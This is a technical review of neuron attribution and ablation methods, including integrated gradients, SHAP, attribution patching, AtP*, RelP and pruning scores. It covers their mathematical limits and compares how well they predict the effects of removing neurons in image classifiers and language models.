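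| F(h) | Near h = 1, F | F(0) | F(1) | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | rises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3h up to h = ½, then 2 − h | falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − h up to h = ½, then h | rises | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With only one activation, completeness fixes the score at F(1) − F(0), which doesn't depend on the slope at 1. So a positive score doesn't imply that raising the activation would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to it.

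Ablating h to 0 gives exactly the same three numbers, so the example is no reason to replace integrated gradients with ablation. Both compare the actual value with a distant baseline. A plain gradient would identify all three slopes correctly, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it does so reliably for small enough changes.

They also tested trained networks, because these might be better behaved than the worst case. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. The tasks were to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also did no better than chance on images. Completeness therefore can't be the only cause of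 failure on images.

### Replies to the theorem

One objection to the theorem is that it allows for too many models. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that common methods identify a linear model correctly and that stronger assumptions can make the methods work in other cases. Günther and colleagues investigate which assumptions are enough. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones, and gradients are informative for differentiable functions only under added assumptions, such as small slopes and curvature. A gradient gives the slope at one point, and without such limits it doesn't show how far that slope continues. An explanation can also become informative if its provider guarantees that it holds throughout a neighbourhood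 of the input.

Another reply is that researchers who study a network's neurons can run the network, so they don't have to rely on the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it by evaluating the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output when the feature changes by up to 5%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detection with only five evaluations for one feature. For ten features together, they estimate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations. Varying a single neuron's activation and recording the output directly therefore takes few evaluations.

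*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts criticisms of this kind as guidance for research but argues against giving up imperfect methods. That is reasonable if the scores contain some information about the question being asked, and researchers can test whether they do.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a test on 116 features of a language model, which are learned patterns in its activations rather than single neurons. It compares each feature's SHAP and integrated gradients scores with the effect of steering, which means pushing the feature's activation up or down. Both scores correlated weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28). Their correlations with its direction, meaning whether raising the activation raised or lowered the output, ranged from −0.16 to −0.05, and none was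 statistically distinguishable from zero.

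## How do gradient shortcuts estimate the effect of removal?

Measuring one neuron's effect directly takes only a few forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), but a large model has too many neurons to test them all. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. By that count, a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, contains 2.7 billion units, and each needs its own forward pass. At ten passes a second, testing them all on this one prompt would take more than eight years.

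Attribution patching estimates all 2.7 billion effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers can then ablate only the neurons with the largest estimates.

### The first-order estimate

Let f(r) be the loss when a neuron's activation is r, and let a be its actual activation. Close to a, the tangent to the curve is a good approximation:

f(r) ≈ f(a) + (r − a) · g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation in the intact model. The estimated change in loss is therefore

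(replacement − activation) × gradient

A forward pass on the original prompt gives every activation a, a forward pass on another prompt gives every replacement value r, and a backward pass gives every gradient g. Zero ablation doesn't need the second forward pass because r is always 0, so the estimate is −a · g.

The average gradient between a and r would give the exact change in loss. Attribution patching uses the gradient at a instead, so it is accurate if the gradient stays nearly constant between them. For the neuron whose activation is near 2.5, zero ablation raises the loss by 2.08, but the estimate is only 0.24. The estimate is too low because the gradient is small where the model is already confident and grows as the activation falls. For mean ablation, which barely changes the activation, the estimate is −0.0012 and the true change is −0.0006.

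The idea comes from research on pruning. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990, used a Taylor expansion (an approximation built from the slope, the curvature and higher derivatives) to predict which weights could be removed from a network. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, applied the slope term to whole feature maps and compared the estimates with the effects of actual removal. Within a layer, the rank correlation was 0.58 to 0.81, depending on the network and dataset. Across layers it was only 0.02 to 0.37, because the scale of the scores varied with depth. Rescaling each layer's scores raised it to between 0.55 and 0.78. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the size of a filter's weights predicted the effect of removal across layers better than the rescaled slope term did (0.67 against 0.55).

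*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes the first-order expansion as the most common way to estimate a change in loss. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) notes that many pruning methods rely on it, but that calculating and storing gradients for transformers takes a lot of compute and memory.

### Why the signed estimate fails on average loss

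Molchanov and colleagues used the absolute value of activation times gradient. The signed version, averaged over the training data, contains almost no information about the effect of removal, even though it seems more natural because the change in loss has a sign.

An MLP layer's output is a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ + c. Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output at one token position. By the chain rule, the gradient for neuron i's activation is

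gᵢ = vᵢ · d

and the gradient of the average loss L with respect to the neuron's outgoing weights is

∂L/∂vᵢ = average of aᵢd

Multiplying the first equation by aᵢ and averaging gives

average of aᵢgᵢ = vᵢ · (average of aᵢd) = vᵢ · ∂L/∂vᵢ

When training without weight decay reaches a stationary point, the gradient of the average loss is zero for every weight. The estimated effect of zero ablation is then zero for every neuron, even one whose removal would ruin the model, because the gradient measures only the local slope and not how steeply the loss rises further away.

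Weight decay adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. At a stationary point of the combined objective, ∂L/∂vᵢ = −λvᵢ, and the estimated change in loss becomes

−(average of aᵢgᵢ) = λ‖vᵢ‖²

where ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the neuron's list of outgoing weights. The estimate now ranks neurons by that length alone, which a researcher could read off the weights without running the model. An optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient by its typical size, gives a weighted version of the same sum of squares.

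Mean and resample ablation have the same problem if the layer has a trained constant c. Their estimates include an extra term, the average activation times the average gradient. The average gradient is vᵢ · ∂L/∂c, which is also zero at a stationary point. In models whose MLP layers have no such constant, the extra term can be nonzero.

Large language models are not trained to a stationary point. Developers usually stop when they have used the planned computation, while the loss is still falling. Smaller networks often don't reach one either. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are rare in trained convolutional networks. The signed average is therefore not exactly zero in practice. It is vᵢ · ∂L/∂vᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's outgoing weights are scaled up. This rate shows which neurons further training would strengthen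 or weaken, which may not match the damage from removing them.

The derivation applies only to the training loss averaged over the training data. The average need not be zero on French text alone or when the metric is a logit difference. The derivation also doesn't apply to counterfactual patching, because the replacement changes with the input.

### Absolute values, squares and curvature

Practitioners respond to this problem in three ways. They average the absolute value of activation times gradient, average its square, or add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

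change in loss ≈ −a · g + ½a² · h

where h is the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes. A small example shows how these differ. A network has one neuron with activation 1 on two inputs and an outgoing weight of 1, so it predicts 1 both times. Its loss is half the squared error. The weight is already the best possible if the two targets are 2 and 0, and also if they are both 1.

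| Average over the two inputs | Targets 2 and 0 | Targets 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True change in loss from removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signed first-order estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute first-order estimate | 1 | 0 |
| Half the squared first-order estimate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second-order term | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removal does the same damage in both cases, but only the second-order term estimates it correctly in both. The absolute value depends on how much the gradient varies from input to input. Molchanov and colleagues justify using it by arguing that this variation predicts the effect of removal well in practice. In the second column, the network fits its targets perfectly, so the gradient does not vary.

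Squares have a stronger justification. If the labels occur as often as the model's probabilities imply, the average squared gradient equals the average second derivative of the log loss, so half the squared estimate can replace the curvature term. Half the squared error is, up to a constant, the log loss of a model in which targets scatter around the prediction with a variance of 1. Only the first pair of targets scatters this way, and a language model with well-calibrated probabilities is closer to that case. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) instead uses squares because it defines importance as the squared change in loss. It reports that even its first-order approximation agrees well with true removal.

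Absolute values and squares help only if researchers take them before averaging over inputs. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) drops the first-order term on the grounds that the gradient is about zero. It then defines a "Taylor importance" that averages each weight's gradient over the data before taking the absolute value, so the score is zero for every neuron at a stationary point.

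Molchanov and colleagues also found that absolute values were a better guide to pruning even when the effects were measured rather than estimated. They measured the true effect of removing each feature map in an image classifier, then pruned in two different orders. Removing the maps with the smallest absolute effects first preserved accuracy better than starting with the maps whose removal lowered the loss most. The removals that lowered the loss most also changed the network a lot, and these changes made it unstable as they accumulated.

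Optimal Brain Damage assumes a stationary point and keeps only the second-order term. The *Taxonomy* found that restoring the first-order term improved results significantly for some networks. Second derivatives also take longer to compute. In the implementation by Molchanov and colleagues, they took 30 times as long as the first-order score, although the team says a better implementation might take only 50% longer. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) summarises the trade-off as a much faster calculation for a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

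Most second-order methods keep only each unit's own curvature and ignore the mixed derivatives hᵢⱼ between pairs. To second order, the interaction between two zero ablations is aᵢaⱼhᵢⱼ, so this simplification assumes that neurons don't interact.

Even the second-order estimate uses only derivatives at the actual activation. In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) shrank neurons' weights towards zero in small steps and recorded the gradient at each one. For some neurons, the gradient started small but rose sharply as the weights shrank, so a score based on the starting point would have marked them as safe to remove. They therefore scored each neuron by summing weight size times gradient size over all the steps. The table shows a ResNet56's accuracy on CIFAR-10, initially 93.5%, after pruning by different scores without further training.

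| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 42.4% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Gradient size | 77.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| Weight size × gradient size | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% |
| The same product, summed over the steps | 93.2% | 92.8% | 85.4% |

Pruning by the local product works almost as well as pruning by the sum until the pruning becomes extreme, when accuracy falls to that of random guessing among ten classes. The sum adds sizes, which are never negative, so it does not estimate the signed change in loss.

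### Two ways to miss an important neuron

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank units by the absolute size of the estimate and patch them one at a time from the top. A false positive wastes one run, but a false negative may be so far down the list that nobody tests it. They identify two common causes of false negatives.

The first problem is saturation, which Kramár and colleagues found mainly in attention. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first one's score is higher by 8. Its weight is then 0.9997, and the slope of the weight with respect to the score difference is 0.0003. If a patch reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the softmax exactly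 for each patched query or key (the signals that determine the scores) and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

MLP neurons need no such correction for their own nonlinear function if researchers patch the activation itself, as Kramár and colleagues do. A real ablation would give the same result if they patched the sum that enters the function instead, but the gradient estimate would be zero for an inactive ReLU neuron even if the replacement would activate it. Saturation later in the network remains a problem. In network A, the estimate for each neuron is zero, which is correct for removing either one alone, but adding the two estimates misses the effect of removing both.

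The second cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Self-repair often gives these two effects opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

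GradDrop, the proposed fix, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, leaving out the pass that blocks the neuron's own layer, which always gives 0. In the example, suppose the whole indirect effect runs through one layer of a 36-layer model. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, and blocking each of the other 34 layers gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 34 × 0.01)/35, or about 0.04. This is still below the true effect, but it is about four times the original estimate, so the neuron ranks higher. GradDrop needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if the passes share intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both fixes AtP*.

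### Results for MLP neurons

The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt gave the city Barcelona and asked for its country, and the replacement activations came from the same prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona. The metric was the loss on "Spain". Performance was measured by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the neurons with the largest true effects.

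Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative tested, including patching in random order, patching random subsets and patching fixed blocks of neurons. It missed some strong neurons, but only a small minority, since finding 90% of the strongest neurons took far fewer passes than finding all of them. It worked only somewhat less well on two unrelated passages of text, so it doesn't seem to require carefully matched prompts.

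GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that had been missed most badly in the 12-billion-parameter model. For the three most significant of these, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

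The benefit mostly disappeared when Kramár and colleagues averaged over 100 prompt pairs that required the model to choose between "a" and "an", because effects that nearly cancel on one pair usually don't on another. They therefore recommend AtP* for neurons on a single prompt pair and plain attribution patching for neurons on a larger set. With both methods, they take the absolute value on each pair before averaging, so positive and negative effects don't cancel across pairs as they do in the stationarity argument.

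These results concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues give no evidence on how closely the estimates match the size of the true effects. A researcher who needs the change in loss itself still has to measure it by ablation. Kramár and colleagues also expect the estimates to be better for neurons than for whole layers, because replacing a larger component changes the network more, which makes the tangent a worse approximation.

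### Checking for missed neurons

A researcher who has confirmed the top 1,024 neurons may want to know how large an effect could still be hidden among the rest. Kramár and colleagues use random subsets to answer this.

1. Patch a random subset of the remaining neurons, including each with a small probability p, such as 1%, and record the joint effect.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. For each neuron, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of those with it. The difference estimates the neuron's own effect.
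4. Use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with different variances, to test the hypothesis that the neuron's true effect is at least θ.
5. Find the smallest θ that the test rejects for every remaining neuron.

If every test rejects, we can conclude at the 99% level that no remaining neuron has an effect larger than θ. This conclusion needs no correction for the number of neurons, because if one neuron's effect did exceed θ, its own test would reject only 1% of the time.

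The method assumes that effects roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues prove that if neurons interact only in pairs, the estimate for a neuron is off by p times the sum of its interactions with the others. In network A, each neuron has a true effect of 0 and an interaction of 1 with the other, so when p is 1%, the estimate is 0.01. The check therefore can't reveal redundant neurons, as it is meant only to estimate the effect of patching one neuron alone. Many small interactions are a greater concern. For the Chinchilla prompt, a 1% subset would contain 27 million neuron positions, and replacing so many at once could push the model far from its normal behaviour.

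### RelP

The fixes in AtP* adjust the estimate after finding out where gradients fail. RelP instead changes the rules of the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation:

score = (replacement − activation) × coefficient

The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, the software treats some of the numbers it has just computed as constants. The version that Arora and colleagues apply to single neurons uses these rules:

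| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | divides the stream by its size S | treats S as constant |
| Attention | adds up values from other positions, using attention weights | treats the attention weights as constant |
| SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | multiplies z by σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid | treats σ(z) as constant |
| Product of two signals | multiplies them | halves the gradient to each |

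A gated neuron, the kind used in Llama models, involves the last two rules. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs, z and u, and its activation is

a = z · σ(z) · u

If z = 2 and u = 3, the activation is about 5.28, since σ(2) is about 0.88. Multiplying each signal by its gradient is meant to divide this total between the two signals.

| Backward pass | Share of z | Share of u | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
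| Ordinary gradient | 6.55 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| σ(z) constant | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.56 |
| σ(z) constant and gradients halved | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

With the ordinary gradient, the shares add up to more than twice the activation. Treating σ(z) as a constant leaves the product 0.88zu, and halving the gradients then removes the double counting. Without the halving, credit would double at every gated layer, so a path through five of them would get 32 times the credit it should.

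The other operations are linear once their multipliers are constant, and linear steps preserve the total automatically. If yⱼ = Σₖ Aⱼₖxₖ and m is the output being explained, then

Σₖ xₖ · ∂m/∂xₖ = Σⱼ (Σₖ Aⱼₖxₖ) · ∂m/∂yⱼ = Σⱼ yⱼ · ∂m/∂yⱼ

The credit entering the step equals the credit leaving it. If we apply this from the last layer to the first, the scores at each layer, including those for whatever bypasses it in the residual stream, add up to m. RelP therefore achieves completeness with a single backward pass.

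The proof requires a baseline of zero and a network without added constants. With a counterfactual baseline, RelP multiplies the same coefficients by the differences in activation, and these products are not guaranteed to add up to the difference in output. Added constants receive some of the credit that would otherwise go to neurons. For example, Network A can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂). At h₁ = h₂ = 1 the ReLU is off, so both neurons score 0 and the constant 1 gets all the credit. For ReLU networks like this one, RelP is the same as activation times gradient, so it also fails to detect contributions hidden by saturation.

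Completeness does not make RelP a good estimate of removal, because the true effects of removing neurons one at a time need not add up to the output. RelP treats attention weights as constant, so it omits a neuron's effect on which tokens later heads attend to, which a real ablation would include. It also omits the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation.

The case for using RelP instead of patching is therefore empirical. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with true patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The scores are for whole MLP layers at each token position, so they don't show that RelP estimates the effects of single neurons equally well.

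Kramár and colleagues give a reason to expect that treating the size of the residual stream as constant will help less for single neurons than for whole layers. In a toy network consisting only of a normalising step, they compared the ordinary gradient with one that treats the size as constant. The second gradient generally gave the better approximation when a patch changed the stream's direction by more than 60 degrees, but often the worse one when the patch was small. Replacing a whole layer's output can change the stream a lot, while replacing one neuron's activation usually changes it very little.

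## Which scores best find the neurons a network depends on?

Conductance, Shapley values, attribution patching and RelP can rank the same neurons differently. To decide which ranking to trust, researchers usually remove the neurons with the highest or lowest scores and measure the damage. This test is partly circular, because attribution methods are meant to improve on ablation. If scores are judged against the effect of removing one neuron, an attribution method can at best reproduce that effect faster. For a method meant to reveal what single ablation misses, such as a neuron whose role others take over when it is removed, disagreement with single ablation may count in its favour.

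### The test can decide the winner

In networks A and B, the better score depends entirely on whether the researcher removes the neurons one at a time or together.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Fall in output from removing each neuron alone | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sum of gradient times activation | 0 | 2 |
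| Sum of integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in output from removing both | 1 | 1 |

Gradient times activation exactly predicts the effect of removing each neuron on its own, while integrated gradients are off by a half each time. When the neurons are removed together, integrated gradients are exact and gradient times activation is off by 1 in both networks.

In any network, the integrated gradients of a layer's neurons add up to the exact effect of removing the whole layer, a property called completeness. A harder test uses an outcome that neither score is guaranteed to match. For example, a researcher can remove only part of a layer, use new inputs, or choose neurons with one replacement value and test them with another.

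### Two early tests on image classifiers

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler scores on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in its hidden layers. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they silenced each method's ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and recorded how much the logit of the predicted class fell. For a feature-selection test, they used each method to choose a few filters and trained a new classifier on those filters alone to distinguish five kinds of object.

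| Score | Correlation with single ablation | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |

Gradient times activation matched ablation best. Dhamdhere and colleagues had expected this and regarded it as an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. They considered the test useful mainly for separating conductance and gradient times activation from activation and internal influence.

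The correlations are also limited because each method was tested on its own ten filters, so a method could order its ten perfectly and still miss the filters that mattered most. Dhamdhere and colleagues partly addressed this by silencing filters together until the classifier changed its answer. When they silenced filters in order of conductance, this took 3.7 filters on average, and only three images needed more than ten. Silencing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer on only five images. One likely reason is that internal influence ignores how active a filter is, and silencing an inactive filter changes nothing.

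Conductance did best in the feature-selection test, averaged over four sets of five labels. The two sets with separate results had 82 and 84 test images, judging by the printed percentages. With so few images, conductance's 3-point lead over gradient times activation with 20 filters could be chance, but its 12-point lead with five filters is probably real. The test avoids the circularity because it involves no ablation. However, it measures how well a new classifier can predict the class from a filter's activation, not how much the original network relies on that filter.

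Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether neurons' scores predict the effect of removing a group of them. In each of two convolutional layers of an MNIST classifier, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image and reset them to those values. They compared the resulting change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. They used the same neurons for every scoring method, so no method was tested on an easier set.

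| Score | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, simplest rule | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Integrated gradients were no better than a single gradient. Using ten times as many steps didn't help, so the numerical integration was not the problem. Completeness applies only to removing the whole layer, and this test left 90% of the neurons in place. DeepLIFT's default rules, which include one designed for cases where integrated gradients also fail, reduced the error by 8% in the first layer and 43% in the second.

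Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the tie, because plain gradients fail under saturation. They measured the output before the final softmax to avoid saturation there. Dhamdhere and colleagues also used the score before the softmax, so neither test included a setting where integrated gradients should have a clear advantage.

### An audit of seven scores in five language models

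In the largest test of this kind, *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues zeroed rows of the weight matrices in five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each row holds the weights that produce one of the matrix's outputs, so zeroing the row sets that output to zero. For each score, they ranked the rows of the attention and MLP layers together, zeroed a percentage of them all at once, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text without retraining.

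The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. RelP takes its coefficients from relevance propagation. Wanda is a pruning score that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. The last column compares the rankings from 8 passages of text with those from 128.

| Score | Lowest 10% zeroed | Lowest 30% zeroed | Highest 5% zeroed | Rank correlation |
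|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 97.8 | 653,000 | 0.965 |
| Relevance propagation | 219 | 830 | 611,000 | 0.913 |
| Average of these two rankings | 16.2 | 66.1 | 3,260,000 | 0.945 |
| Mean activation | 8,689 | 139,874 | 715,000 | 0.994 |
| Wanda | 20,028 | 360,083 | 38,100 | 0.9998 |
| Weight size | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 | |
| Random | 40,100 | 762,286 | 101 | |

The split-half correlations that Mishra used can show that a ranking is mostly noise, but a high correlation doesn't show that the ranking is right. Ranking rows by their position in the matrix, for example, would be perfectly reproducible. Mean activation ranks the rows almost identically whichever passages a researcher uses, yet zeroing the 30% it ranks lowest destroys the model.

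The scores differ mainly in how well they find rows the model can do without. Zeroing the top 5% of rows by mean activation did as much damage as zeroing the top 5% by integrated gradients. Both left the model worse than uniform guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000 with this model's vocabulary. Zeroing random rows did far less damage, although perplexity rose to 101 in one set of random draws and 5,647 in another. Rows with large activations tend to matter in this model, but many rows with small activations matter too.

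Zeroing 30% of the rows badly damages the model even when the rows are chosen using the better scores. Average accuracy on eight standard tasks fell from 67% to 38% with integrated gradients and to 29% with relevance propagation. The latter is no better than the 32% for random rows, although the two differed enormously in perplexity. With only 10% of the rows zeroed, accuracy was 58% with integrated gradients, 33% with relevance propagation and 31% with random removal.

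The ordering also changes between models. Zeroing the neurons ranked lowest by relevance propagation did less damage than using integrated gradients in the two smallest models and more in the other three. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the lowest 10% by mean activation or by Wanda left perplexity at its original 19.0, while using integrated gradients raised it to 57. At 30%, using integrated gradients raised it to 135 and using mean activation raised it to 188 million. The attribution scores therefore have a large advantage at 30%, but they don't do better at every rate in every model.

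### What the audit's controls rule out

A score could do well just by avoiding the layers where removal is most harmful, even if it couldn't distinguish between rows within a layer. Eswar and colleagues checked this by zeroing the same number of rows in each layer as the score had chosen, but picking them at random.

| Rows zeroed (30%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 97.8 | 229 |
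| Random, same number in each layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Lowest by relevance propagation | 830 | 724 |
| Random, same number in each layer | 459 | 649 |
| Random, any layer | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |

The choice of rows matters for integrated gradients, since removing random rows from the same layers raises perplexity more than tenfold further. For relevance propagation, removing random rows from the same layers does slightly less damage than removing the rows it selected, so its whole advantage over random removal in these two models could come from how it distributes the removals across layers. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the averaged ranking, which reached 66.1 in LLaMA, and conclude that the choice of layers doesn't explain the result. That conclusion holds for the averaged ranking and for integrated gradients, but not for relevance propagation alone.

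Another control averaged the ranking from relevance propagation with a shuffled copy of the ranking from integrated gradients. This lowered perplexity in LLaMA from 830, with relevance propagation alone, to 119, even though the shuffled ranking contained no information about which neurons matter. Averaging with the unshuffled ranking lowered perplexity further, to 66.1, so integrated gradients did add information, but most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

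Eswar and colleagues also report that rows on which the two methods disagree carry a stronger signal than the averaged ranking, but their comparison zeroes different numbers of rows. In LLaMA, zeroing the rows that only relevance propagation placed in its lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 66.1 for the averaged ranking. The two methods' lists share about two thirds of their rows, so the first set, as defined, contains only about 10% of the model's rows. Zeroing the lowest 10% by the averaged ranking gave a better perplexity, 16.2. Zeroing only the shared rows, about 20% of the model's rows, left perplexity almost unchanged at 10.7. This suggests that a low ranking from both methods is a good sign that a row is dispensable.

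The audit tests much larger sets than a study of single neurons would, since 30% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's 1,376,256 rows is about 413,000. Each gated MLP neuron has two incoming rows, and zeroing either one silences it, so zeroing a random 30% of rows would silence 51% of the neurons. A score that ranks a neuron's two rows alike silences fewer neurons for the same number of rows, which gives it an advantage over random removal even if it doesn't identify which neurons matter.

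A separate experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct used attribution scores to find rows linked to complying with harmful requests. Zeroing those rows raised the refusal rate for prompts about hate and crime to 82–95%, although integrated gradients and relevance propagation shared only 3–6% of their top-ranked rows.

### Finding a small set of neurons

Finding a few neurons that carry one behaviour is a different task from finding thousands that a model can lose. Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on this task in Llama 3.1 8B, using the sentence pairs on subject-verb agreement. They ranked the MLP neurons by each score, took the top k, and varied k. With m as the average logit difference between the right and the wrong verb, they calculated

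share = (m with some neurons ablated − m with all ablated) / (m of the intact model − m with all ablated)

They calculated this share twice, once with only the selected neurons intact and once with only the selected neurons ablated. For a perfect set, the first share, which they call faithfulness, is 1 and the second is 0. Using both guards against errors that one alone would miss, since keeping a single neuron gives a perfect result in network A, and ablating a single neuron does so in network B.

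RelP found the set of about 200 neurons that nearly reproduces the model's preference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, averaged over four sentence types, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one. RelP also did better when the scores had no paired sentence to use as a baseline, and when the test replaced activations with zeros instead of means. There were few exceptions, but one was a set of learned features from the residual stream, where RelP brought no improvement. The choice of unit mattered even more than the choice of score. Circuits made of hidden MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs.

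Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients to hidden neurons, but they did not test it. Their printed formula instead moves one neuron's activation at a time, which with enough steps would equal each neuron's effect under counterfactual patching. The software must have moved many neurons together, because ten backward passes can't follow a separate path for each of the model's 458,752 neurons. The comparison therefore shows which score chose the better set of neurons, but not which one estimates a single neuron's effect more accurately.

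RelP did better than integrated gradients in this test, but the audit's relevance propagation, which uses closely related rules, did worse than integrated gradients in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Both results can hold because the audit found its clearest differences among the lowest-ranked neurons and on general text, while this test covers the highest-ranked neurons on one grammatical task. A score can identify the main contributors to a behaviour and still be unreliable about which of the remaining neurons are safe to remove.

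Arora and colleagues checked individual predictions of RelP in a case study on the chat version of the model. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state, despite that group's high scores.

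They also tested one neuron on its own, the highest-scoring one in the "capital" group. Across 50 similar questions, they multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most questions, some factor in this range changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is direct evidence that a high score can identify a neuron with a large individual effect, but they tested only one neuron and chose it because its score was high.

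RelP loses its lead on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark's circuit discovery test keeps varying proportions of the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks and measures how far the share defined above is from 1 on average, so a score of 0 is perfect. For Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report 0.08 for RelP, 0.08 for attribution patching, 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients, and 0.74 for random selection. On these averages, RelP ties with attribution patching, which uses a single ordinary gradient, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark. Their figures for the older methods come from the benchmark's original 2025 paper, so the comparison omits later entries. This test also scores whole heads and blocks, so it can't show which method is best for neurons.

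### Different scores, different neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, published in May 2026, reports that two scores can both pass a causal test while selecting largely different neurons. The test would support both rankings if the neurons were the same. The paper compares RelP with a version of integrated gradients on six tasks in five models, using the neurons that rank in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples.

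Ablating the neurons chosen for a task reduced accuracy on that task more than ablating neurons chosen for other tasks. The difference averaged 29.4 percentage points for integrated gradients and 26.8 for RelP. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 and 5.4 points, because the same large components appeared in the circuits of most tasks. On this evidence, both scores can find neurons that matter for one task in particular, and neither is clearly better.

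Yet of all the neurons that either method selected for a task, only 16% on average were in both sets. There are at least two possible explanations. The tasks may depend on many neurons that can partly replace one another, so ablating different selections causes similar damage. Or ablating the shared 16% may cause nearly all the damage, and most of the other neurons may have little effect. Separately ablating the shared neurons and those unique to each method would distinguish these explanations.

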